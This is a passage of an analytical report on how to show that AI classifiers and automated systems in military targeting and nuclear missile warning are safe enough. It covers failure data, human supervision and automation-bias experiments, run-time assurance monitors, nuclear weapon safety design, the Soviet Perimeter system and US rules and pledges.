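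Incident reports describe failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times the system worked, which armed forces rarely publish. The Patriot's record in Iraq is unusual because the Defense Science Board gave the number of flights. No comparable figure has been published for Maven. The reports on Minab don't show whether Maven's users corrected, say, fifty stale records before the war and missed one, or missed every stale record and were lucky that most still described military sites.

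They also do not show whether people would have done better without Maven. Mistakes happened under the older methods too. In August 2021, before the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Two examples cannot show which method is safer without a count of strikes and errors for each.

Near misses would be more informative than disasters because there are more of them. In Iraq, Patriot software may have classified friendly aircraft as missiles many times while the crews held their fire. A count of those errors would be better evidence of the classifier's reliability than two shoot-downs are, but the board's public summary does not give one. The board admits that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes even of the incidents themselves. In the Gulf War, the fault that stopped the Patriot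 at Dhahran from tracking a Scud would have stopped any uncorrected Patriot that had run for more than about 20 hours. Nobody had a reason to report the fault in a battery that no Scud came near, and nobody could count such batteries afterwards because the Americans had not connected their recorders.

Even a long investigation report may leave out what an engineer needs. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's report, which the Associated Press obtained in December. The report is almost 400 pages long, and more than 50 of those pages are completely blank. Radar did not detect the drone, no alarm sounded, and the soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes earlier, after an all-clear. The report concludes that the Army made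 every effort to protect them, but it includes sworn statements in which some of the soldiers describe shortcomings. An engineer adding a learned classifier to that radar would need to know why it missed this drone and how many others it detected that week. The parts the Army left readable contain little analysis of what it should improve.

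## Whether human supervision closes the gap

The Patriot crews of 2003 and the staff who planned the Minab strike were supposed to catch errors before anyone fired. Governments promise the same protection for nuclear decisions. The reasoning is that if a person checks a system's output, nobody has to show that the system is safe by itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software which recommends targets has received little scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that it preserves the human role.

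### What a checker adds

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer with probability *m*. The person who checks it accepts a share *a* of its wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of its right ones. The chance that the final answer is wrong is then

m × a + (1 − m) × r

If the program errs once in 1,000 cases and the person catches nine errors in ten, the program's errors get through in one case in 10,000. But if the person also rejects one right answer in 100, that adds an error in about one case in 100, and the final answer is wrong ten times as often as the program's. With a program this accurate, the person reduces total errors only if they reject fewer than about one right answer in 1,100.

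The formula weights false alarms and missed attacks equally, which a commander may not want to do. Like the two-sensor rule, having an officer review only alarms reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

To keep *a* and *r* low, the person needs information about the world that has not come through the program, because otherwise they have nothing to compare its answer with. They need time to look at that information and the competence to judge it, including knowledge of where the program tends to fail. They also need the authority to disagree and superiors who will not punish them for doing so.

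### Experiments on taking advice

People can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject its good advice (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

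Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and more knowledge corrects this. That is plausible, but changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right. Participants also had good reason to want advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

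Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Both estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly had extensive testing and training (8.5% of cases) than when these were still under way (4.6%). This difference had little effect on the civilians.

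These results are encouraging about military training, but they do not prove that it made the difference, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. For a safety claim, the 8.3% also understates how often a mistake would go through, because it counts only cadets who changed their answer to match the AI's. It leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI.

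The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers seem to have counted nearly all the trials, including those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and sensibly kept it. With five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 trials, and the cadets' percentage is based on 516. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

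Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises it in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the essay, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

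This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a machine recommends, but weaker evidence that they check recommendations well. Someone who rejects a recommendation from AI but accepts the same one from an intelligence officer is responding to its source, and the officer may have used the same outdated database as the AI. The pace of work also matters. Shereshevsky imagines an AI system that produces fifty targets a day, where human analysts might have found a hundred in a year. One reviewer in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each target.

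Other participants have trusted machines far too much. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes experiments in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and then heard a robot's opinion. UC Merced's summary of the research, *Study*, reports that about 70% of first choices were right, but only about 50% were right after the robot's unreliable advice, which is no better than chance. The participants had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does, and in interviews they seemed to have taken the task seriously.

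The difference may be due to how well people could see the answer for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants in Australia decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without AI labels on the objects. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. The Merced task, by contrast, was deliberately uncertain. If people rely on a machine mainly when they cannot see the answer themselves, they rely on it most when they are least able to notice its errors. This is always the case in missile warning, because nobody in the command post can see the missile.

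Adding more human supervisors may help less than expected. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to each other less before acting. The automation had weakened the pilots' usual checks on each other.

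### When the machine was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with their own mistaken judgement. The usual account is only that the system recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. In both accounts, the system had better information than the people who decided to fire.

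Five years earlier, Stanislav Petrov had correctly distrusted a machine, partly because he did not expect an attack with only five missiles. The crew of the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats and had good reason to expect an attack. Both compared a display with what they expected an enemy to do. This is one of the most useful checks a person can make, but it works only if those expectations are right, and a crisis distorts them.

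The airliner might have survived if the ship could have fired only when both the crew and the system judged the aircraft hostile. But that rule would also have made the ship more likely to fail to fire on a real attacker.

### What the last person in the chain cannot see

Even an ideal officer can judge only the information they receive. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, thinks this is the neglected danger in nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) welcomes the growing agreement that only people should decide to launch. But he argues that AI in sensors, intelligence analysis and conventional weapons will influence what those people believe is happening, possibly without their knowledge. An error in one system can spread to others, and leaders may become more confident in the resulting picture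 than they should be. In a crisis, they may have no time to ask how AI shaped it.

A careful decision by a person at the end of the process does not close the gap. If a filter removes tracks that do not resemble known missiles, an officer who sees only the remaining tracks cannot catch a missile that the filter removed by mistake.

| Stage | Two research rockets | An attack |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | 2 rockets that resemble known missiles | 2 missiles of a known type and 18 of a new type |
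| Detected by the sensors | 2 tracks | 20 tracks |
| Passed by the filter | 2 tracks | 2 tracks |
| Shown to the officer | 2 tracks | 2 tracks |

If the two tracks look the same in both cases, the officer has to respond the same way in both, and will be wrong in one of them. More training, time or authority would not help. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would decide that two missiles were too few for an attack, which would be sensible reasoning from false information. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, shows that processing a signal can never add information about its source. To tell the two cases apart, the officer needs some other access to the sensors.

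A chain can also create confidence by repeating information. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000, and a classifier is 100 times as likely to report missiles during an attack as at other times. One report from it should raise their estimate to about 9%. Now suppose the report reaches them twice, once from the warning centre and once in an intelligence summary that used the same classifier. If nobody tells them that both reports have the same origin and they treat the reports as independent, they will put the chance at about 91%, even though their arithmetic is correct.

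Shanahan describes how this could happen but gives no nuclear case in which it did. He also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, which is hard to reconcile with SciTec's description of its missile warning software. Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) gives the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, so NORAD could not see it all together.

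Pathfinder probably lets operators notice threats they would once have missed. A command can have that benefit and still keep the kind of separate displays that showed the November 1979 attack warning was false, if it gives its officers time to practise using them.

### When the check is independent

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) treat the human supervisor as one fallible barrier among several. They use the event tree, a method from nuclear power regulation. It starts with an initiating event, such as an AI system generating false threat data, and tracks the probability that each later barrier fails to stop it.

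Suppose such false data appear once in ten years, automatic cross-checks miss one error in 100, and officers miss one in 12, roughly the cadets' rate. If the officers have their own source of information and miss errors independently of the cross-checks, a false threat gets past both about once in 12,000 years. If the officers see only data the cross-checks have already approved, they may miss every error the cross-checks missed. A false threat would then get through about once in 1,000 years, the same as with no officers. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their method is weak at measuring human and organisational failures, so any figure for the officers would be much less certain than the exact numbers used here imply.

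Supervision adds evidence of safety when the person can test the program's assumption against independent evidence. If the program assumes that only missiles produce a certain infrared signal, an officer with a separate radar display can check whether the signal came from a missile, provided the radar has time to detect the object. An officer who sees only the program's conclusion can still catch obvious nonsense, such as the changing missile counts on the screens in June 1980, but would have no way to notice a plausible error.

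Training can also lead officers to make the same mistakes as the classifier. If officers learn what an attack looks like from the simulations that engineers used to train the classifier, both may misidentify an attack unlike those simulations, even if the officers have their own sensor data.

### Testing people and machines together

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, asks what the human-machine team can do "as a single system". Testers cannot work this out by measuring the program and the person separately, because *a* and *r* depend on the program. In the experiments, a sentence about an adviser's training changed how often cadets followed its advice, and extra detail changed how Israeli personnel treated AI. A new screen layout could therefore change how many errors operators catch, even with the same software.

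Improving the program can also weaken human supervision. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people accept more wrong advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. If engineers make a program's errors ten times rarer but operators then miss 40% of them instead of 10%, the number of errors that get through falls by 60% rather than 90%.

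This makes the joint test difficult to design. By the 3/*n* rule, testers can show that operators miss fewer than one in 100 of the program's errors if the operators catch all 300 errors in a test. If the program errs once in 1,000 cases, the test needs about 300,000 cases. Testers can save time by planting errors, and Horowitz and Kahn made about half of the advice in their study wrong. But frequent errors make people more careful, so such a test would probably overstate how well operators check a program that is nearly always right.

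The most realistic test would show operators a false attack during an ordinary shift without warning anyone, but that would deliberately recreate the false alarm of November 1979. Tests therefore have to use a simulator, where the operators know that no missiles are coming. Testers can measure how well a team sorts routine tracks there, but they can only guess how the same people would treat the program's advice if they believed they were under nuclear attack.

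## Limiting what the system can do

If testers can only guess how a component and its operators would behave in a nuclear crisis, engineers can try to restrict the component so that even its worst output cannot cause a catastrophe. For example, a faulty program is less dangerous if it can only change the colour of a symbol on a screen than if it can delete the symbol.

A scope limit can restrict a system's task, its operating conditions or its authority to act, and each kind of limit needs different evidence. The false-track software for American warning satellites could be limited in all three ways.

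| Limit on | Example | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The software marks tracks from one type of satellite and does nothing else | An inspection of its inputs and outputs |
| Operating conditions | It runs only while the sensors work normally | A monitor that checks the sensors, and a log of when it switched the software off |
| Authority | It cannot remove a track or send a message to a command post | A search for any connection that would let it, and tests that try to make it do so |

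Limits on authority are usually the easiest to demonstrate, because an engineer can check that a cable or a permission does not exist. Limits on operating conditions are harder to demonstrate. A clock can show that a Patriot battery has run for more than 20 hours, but no instrument reliably detects when an enemy is using a new decoy.

### A monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance enforces a limit while the system is working. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the basic design, which works in four steps:

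1. A complex controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action.
2. A simple monitor predicts where that action would take the machine, and whether a backup action could still keep the machine safe from there.
3. If it could, a switching rule lets the proposed action through.
4. If it could not, the switch carries out the backup action instead, and returns control when the danger has passed.

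Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks every half second. The car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At 36 metres from the wall, the controller's command is to hold its speed. The monitor allows this because half a second later the car would be 26 metres away and could still stop. At 26 metres the controller gives the same command, but following it would leave only 16 metres, so the monitor brakes and the car stops a metre from the wall.

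The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can retrain the neural network without repeating the safety proof. They need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are much simpler than the network.

But the calculation assumes that the brakes work as expected. If a wet road means they slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The same monitor would not intervene until the car was 26 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 12 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for a range of conditions, for example by always assuming a wet road, but the monitor will then interrupt the controller earlier than necessary on a dry one.

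### Results from two aircraft

The best-known system of this kind in military service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced in 2014. Here the pilot is the complex controller. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

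In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so one count may be older. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from flying into the ground. That figure is harder to assess than the rescues, and a count of rescues does not show how often the system pulled up needlessly or too late.

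Earlier safeguards had relied on the pilot to act. An engineer on the programme told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate. Unconscious pilots could not respond to warnings, and others ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. A pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash.

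Even pulling up is sometimes unsafe, so the requirements forbid it during landing, during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. A failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system must not act when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. These exceptions are manageable because the aircraft can usually detect when they apply and the pilot can usually fly safely without the system.

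A newer design has had a short trial on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI agent can also fly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024. Their system blends the pilot's command with a backup command, which in most of the design is a level turn away from danger:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the system intervenes. With β = 2, the backup has a weight of 2% when *h* is 2, 37% when *h* is 0.5, and 100% when no margin remains. The pilot therefore keeps some control until the aircraft reaches the limit.

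The pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. In another, the measured load on the aircraft exceeded the system's 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Capping the pilot's command made this impossible in the mathematical model, but the model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, and the real aircraft responded less precisely. The overshoot was harmless, and engineers can allow for one by setting the limit slightly below the point of danger. But the overshoot shows why they need flight tests as well as a proof.

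Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. Even if the tests were representative of later flights, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The tests also used a human pilot, not an AI. An AI agent has flown the X-62A against simulated opponents, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a similar monitor over a neural network that controlled the X-62A, but only in simulation. These results are encouraging for keeping an aircraft inside a set area. They are weaker evidence about combat because, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the X-62A does not provide real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

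### A warning system cannot climb

A warning system has no equivalent of pulling up, since an alarm, silence and an abstention can each be dangerous.

A simple monitor can also be hard to build. Auto GCAS can be simple because checking a flight path is much easier than flying a combat mission. It needs the aircraft's position, speed and surroundings, all of which it can measure or look up. A monitor for a missile classifier would have to determine whether there was a missile, which is the classifier's own task. If engineers had a simple and reliable way to do that, they could use it instead of the classifier.

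Monitors can still prevent some errors in a warning system by enforcing physical or arithmetical constraints that hold in both peace and war, such as a missile's minimum speed. But these monitors cannot tell a research rocket from the first missile of an attack.

Run-time assurance suits weapons better than warning systems. A monitor could stop an air defence battery from firing into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, whatever the battery's classifier reported. Holding fire would protect those aircraft but also let through any enemy missile that came down the corridor, so the commander would have to decide which risk was worse.

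### Keeping a bomb from exploding by accident

The strongest precedent for a safety limit comes from nuclear weapons. A bomb's designers cannot know whether it will be in a crash, a fire or a lightning strike. In 1968 the Pentagon set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion before a weapon receives its arming signals. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, such as storage and transport, or one in a million in an accident.

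Nobody could test these limits directly, because by the 3/*n* rule they would have to put about three million weapons through representative accidents without a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories instead developed a design based on three principles, and weapons that used it began entering service in 1977.

- **Isolation:** A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon.
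- **Incompatibility:** The only way through the barrier is a switch that responds to a pattern of signals unlike anything an accident would produce.
- **Inoperability:** A part that the weapon needs in order to explode fails in extreme conditions before the barrier does.

Suppose a weapon is caught in a fire and, to use invented figures, its vital part fails permanently at 200°C while the barrier holds until 600°C. The vital part would fail before electricity could get through the barrier, so the weapon couldn't explode. Engineers need to know only that the vital part will reach 200°C before the barrier reaches 600°C, regardless of the fire's cause, fuel or duration. They can find the temperature at which each part fails by heating many copies of both in a laboratory. The argument assumes that the fire won't heat the barrier first. A very uneven fire might, but placing the parts close together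 makes that less likely.

Requiring a signal pattern also lets designers rely on a narrower assumption, that a fault won't reproduce the pattern, rather than on a long list of possible accidents. A damaged wire can easily deliver a steady voltage, but if the switch required a particular sequence of 20 on-off pulses, a random sequence would match it about once in a million tries. Electrical faults aren't truly random, so designers need a pattern that regular interference would not produce.

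No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, but the limits have not always been met. In December 1990 a panel of three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell, reported to the House Armed Services Committee that only about half of American weapons had the modern electrical safety system. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than experts had believed. The panel was also concerned about the Trident II submarine missile. Its warheads surrounded a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate, and they used a conventional explosive that was easier to set off than an available alternative.

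These weaknesses do not discredit the three principles. Many weapons did not have the system, and a barrier against electricity cannot stop a blast or a blow from setting off the explosive directly. But the weaknesses show that even a design that relies on few assumptions about accidents still relies on some, and that experts can be wrong about whether existing weapons meet a limit.

Part of this approach would work for AI. A classifier can be kept disconnected from the launch system, and if a launch order needs codes that the classifier does not have, no faulty output can imitate one. These limits can show that the classifier will not launch a weapon directly, but its output could still mislead someone who can. A bomb's safety devices have the same gap, since they are designed to open when they receive the correct signals, even if the president ordered the attack because of a false warning.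 The approach also relies on a bomb being safe if it stops working in a fire, but a warning system that stops working may miss an attack.

### The conditions for a Soviet launch

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, limited authority to launch by attaching conditions to it. It was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

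Each condition depended on an assumption about the world.

| Condition | What it was supposed to mean | What else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has switched the system on | An attack may be coming | A false alarm or a misjudged crisis |
| The sensors detect a nuclear explosion | An enemy has attacked | An accident with a Soviet weapon, or a bomb from an unexpected source |
| There is no link to the leadership | The leaders are dead | Damaged cables, jamming or a power failure |

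A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whatever its cause, could have met the last two conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the link. An engineer could have proved that Perimeter passed on authority only when all three conditions were met, but the proof would not have shown that the Soviet Union was under attack or that its leaders were dead.

A false radar or satellite warning could not meet Perimeter's conditions, however, because they required evidence of an actual explosion. Leaders who trusted Perimeter might also have felt less pressure to launch on a warning like the one in September 1983, since they could expect retaliation even if they died. It is not known whether Soviet leaders ever reasoned this way.

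Analysts still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semiautonomous and describe an official who receives the authority to launch, but they also cite it as an example of an automated launch system. Austin Long, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, says it would "enable nuclear launch without further leadership action", which fits either description. Russia has not published the design, so outsiders cannot check how much choice the official had. Even a free choice might not have helped much if the official was cut off from Moscow and knew only that the system's conditions had been met.

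Governments may also have a reason to remove limits on a machine's authority. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. They found some, though inconsistent, evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. They do not recommend such systems, but if the finding is right, a leader could make a threat more convincing by giving up the human control that makes an accident less likely.

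### How limits erode

A limit can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose a program predicts which sensors need maintenance, and wrongly reports a fault in a working sensor 5% of the time. At first, these errors only cause unnecessary inspections. Then warning officers get access to the reports and begin to discount alarms from any sensor reported as faulty. If a real attack appears on one sensor, there is now a 5% chance that they will discount it because of the maintenance program, even though the program's code and accuracy have not changed.

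A new data link can also give a system inputs that its original tests didn't cover. For example, engineers might approve a classifier that reads raw radar data, and someone might later connect it to a combined picture of radar and satellite data. That picture might even include the classifier's own earlier reports, which the classifier could then treat as independent confirmation.

Long describes a series of small steps that could change how a president decides. American presidents have a binder of reference material on nuclear options, known as the Black Book. An aide might put its pages on a tablet, and a later version might link to databases. The software could then offer information it predicted the president would want, and eventually recommend what to do. Long thinks each step may be reasonable but calls for considerable caution and probably adds risk. A reviewer who compared each version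 only with the previous one might approve them all, although nobody would have approved replacing the binder directly with the last version.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool moves towards a more dangerous role. It offers the idea for discussion and does not claim that the specialists at its roundtable endorsed it. The Federation also recommends starting with lower-risk uses, including maintenance and the initial sorting of images.

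The proposal is sound, but a firebreak needs a clear trigger, and gradual change may not provide one. For example, the Federation lists image sorting among the lower-risk uses, yet the sorted images are used in American targeting, both nuclear and conventional. Long says this has not produced risky results so far and may help prevent mistakes such as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He may be right, but the risk of an image-sorting program depends on who uses the images, so a list of approved tasks cannot establish how risky it is.

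### A limit that someone can check

Flight testers already write limits that an observer on the ground can easily check. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out the conditions for testing a neural network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The test uses only two aircraft, stays inside a test range, and follows scenarios that the team has already planned and simulated. A safety pilot is ready to take over at any time.

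Now suppose a command approves the false-track software to "assist operators with routine screening". Nobody could say whether a particular use broke that limit, because "assist" and "routine" could mean almost anything. The command could write this instead, with figures chosen for illustration:

| | Written limit | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The software reads tracks from one named type of satellite. It can add a single mark, "probably false". | Compare its actual inputs and outputs with the approved list |
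| Operating conditions | It adds marks only while the sensors report no fault and fewer than 20 tracks await review. Otherwise, all marks disappear within a second. | Simulate a sensor fault, then a queue of 20 tracks, and time the response |
| Authority | It cannot delete, hide or delay a track. Only the operators' screens receive its marks. | Count the tracks that enter the system and reach the screens, and list everything that can read the marks |
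| Fallback | Every operator works one shift a month without marks. | Read the duty rosters |
| Expiry | Approval ends after a year, or as soon as the software, an input or a recipient changes. | Compare the live system with the approved version |

A very simple monitor is enough to check the limit on authority. If 6,500 tracks enter the system in a month, all 6,500 must reach the screens, and a few lines of code can raise an error if any are missing. The monitor does not have to identify which tracks are missiles. The expiry rule provides a trigger for the Federation's firebreak, because connecting the marks to another program would end the approval even if everyone involved thought the change was minor.

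This design also lets operators go back to the screen they had before the software existed, but that works only if enough operators still know how to use it. If the command cut its staff because the software had made the work easier, this backup would fail in an attack. The monthly shifts keep operators in practice, and they would show whether the remaining operators could keep up in peacetime.

The written limit guarantees that the software cannot hide a missile from the operators, but not that they will properly examine one marked "probably false". Because operators must still review every track, a command short of staff would have a strong reason to let them skip the marked ones. That change would not alter any input, output or line of code that the inspector checks.

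## What governments and experts accept as enough

Someone with authority has to decide what evidence is enough to put a system into use. In the United States, two sets of published rules come closest to settling this, one for autonomous weapons and one for the software that controls nuclear weapons. Neither set seems to cover missile warning.

### "Sufficient confidence"

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practical countermeasures. This covers the hardest kind of environment, but the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It also sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on them.

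In 2012, the Department of Defense said the same tests should "ensure" that weapons worked. Scharre (2023) calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no feasible number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy's next countermeasure.

The directive accepts some risk of unintended attacks so that weapons can still carry out their missions. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Three senior officials must approve a weapon before full development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons need tests but not this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other equipment. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield would seem to qualify for this exemption. The Deputy Secretary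 of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when a weapon is probably more likely than usual to face untested conditions.

Two of the directive's rules address environmental assumptions. Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. Before a weapon enters service, they must also confirm that a system exists to detect changes in its environment, data and use that could cause failures. A system that recorded how long crews ran their Patriots might have prevented the deaths at Dhahran. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so these rules do not apply to software that sorts tracks from a warning satellite, which does not fire weapons. They may not apply to a targeting platform such as Maven either.

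### Code that an auditor can read

The rules for nuclear weapons are much stricter. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), amended in 2022, requires a second organisation to check the most critical programs. If the developer is a company, the checkers must work for a different one. They may not share their methods with the developer, and the developer cannot hire them for the same programme for at least three years. They look for sabotage as well as mistakes. Finally, they rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result bit by bit with what the developer delivered.

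Independent checkers would have more trouble with a neural network than with other software. The manual calls for source code that they can easily understand and audit. The code that runs a network may be short and readable, but the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers that nobody can audit by reading. A network could probably meet some of the other requirements, such as behaving deterministically and never modifying its own instructions, if it stopped learning before entering service. The manual's chapter on verification does not mention learned software, so a developer would have to agree with the Air Force on what counts as auditing a network.

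One of the manual's rules would suit missile warning well. If a nuclear weapon system works out its position from two independent sources, such as inertial navigation and radar, neither source necessarily needs an independent check, but the program that combines them would most likely need the strictest one. The false attack warning of November 1979 began in NORAD's computers, not its sensors. Under a similar rule for warning systems, the software that merges satellite and radar data would be checked most thoroughly.

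The manual probably doesn't cover such software, though. It applies to programs that handle data for targeting, arming, launching, releasing, authorising or monitoring the use of a nuclear weapon, or for making one safe, and to programs that connect to them. It traces each critical signal back to "human intent", the action of an authorised person. Software for planning aircraft missions does not need nuclear safety certification, because the operator establishes the intent by entering the target. A false warning would cause harm before this step, by giving the authorised person a reason to act.

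In June 2025, more than 80 safety experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government spent three days rewriting the manual, according to Catanach's *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (2025). Publication was expected later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), but there seems to be no public announcement of a new edition.

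### Pledges about who decides

Governments have made more public promises about human control than about reliability. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, quotes most of the pledges below in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The American law is quoted from *On the Precipice* (2026), a paper by Hays on modernising NC3.

| Pledge | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
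| United States, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Government policy, which US Strategic Command repeated in 2025 |
| Britain, 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI it uses | Government policy |
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
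| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint affirmation by two leaders, not a treaty |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025, Section 1638 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that orders are genuine and the need for human action to carry them out | Statement of policy in a law |

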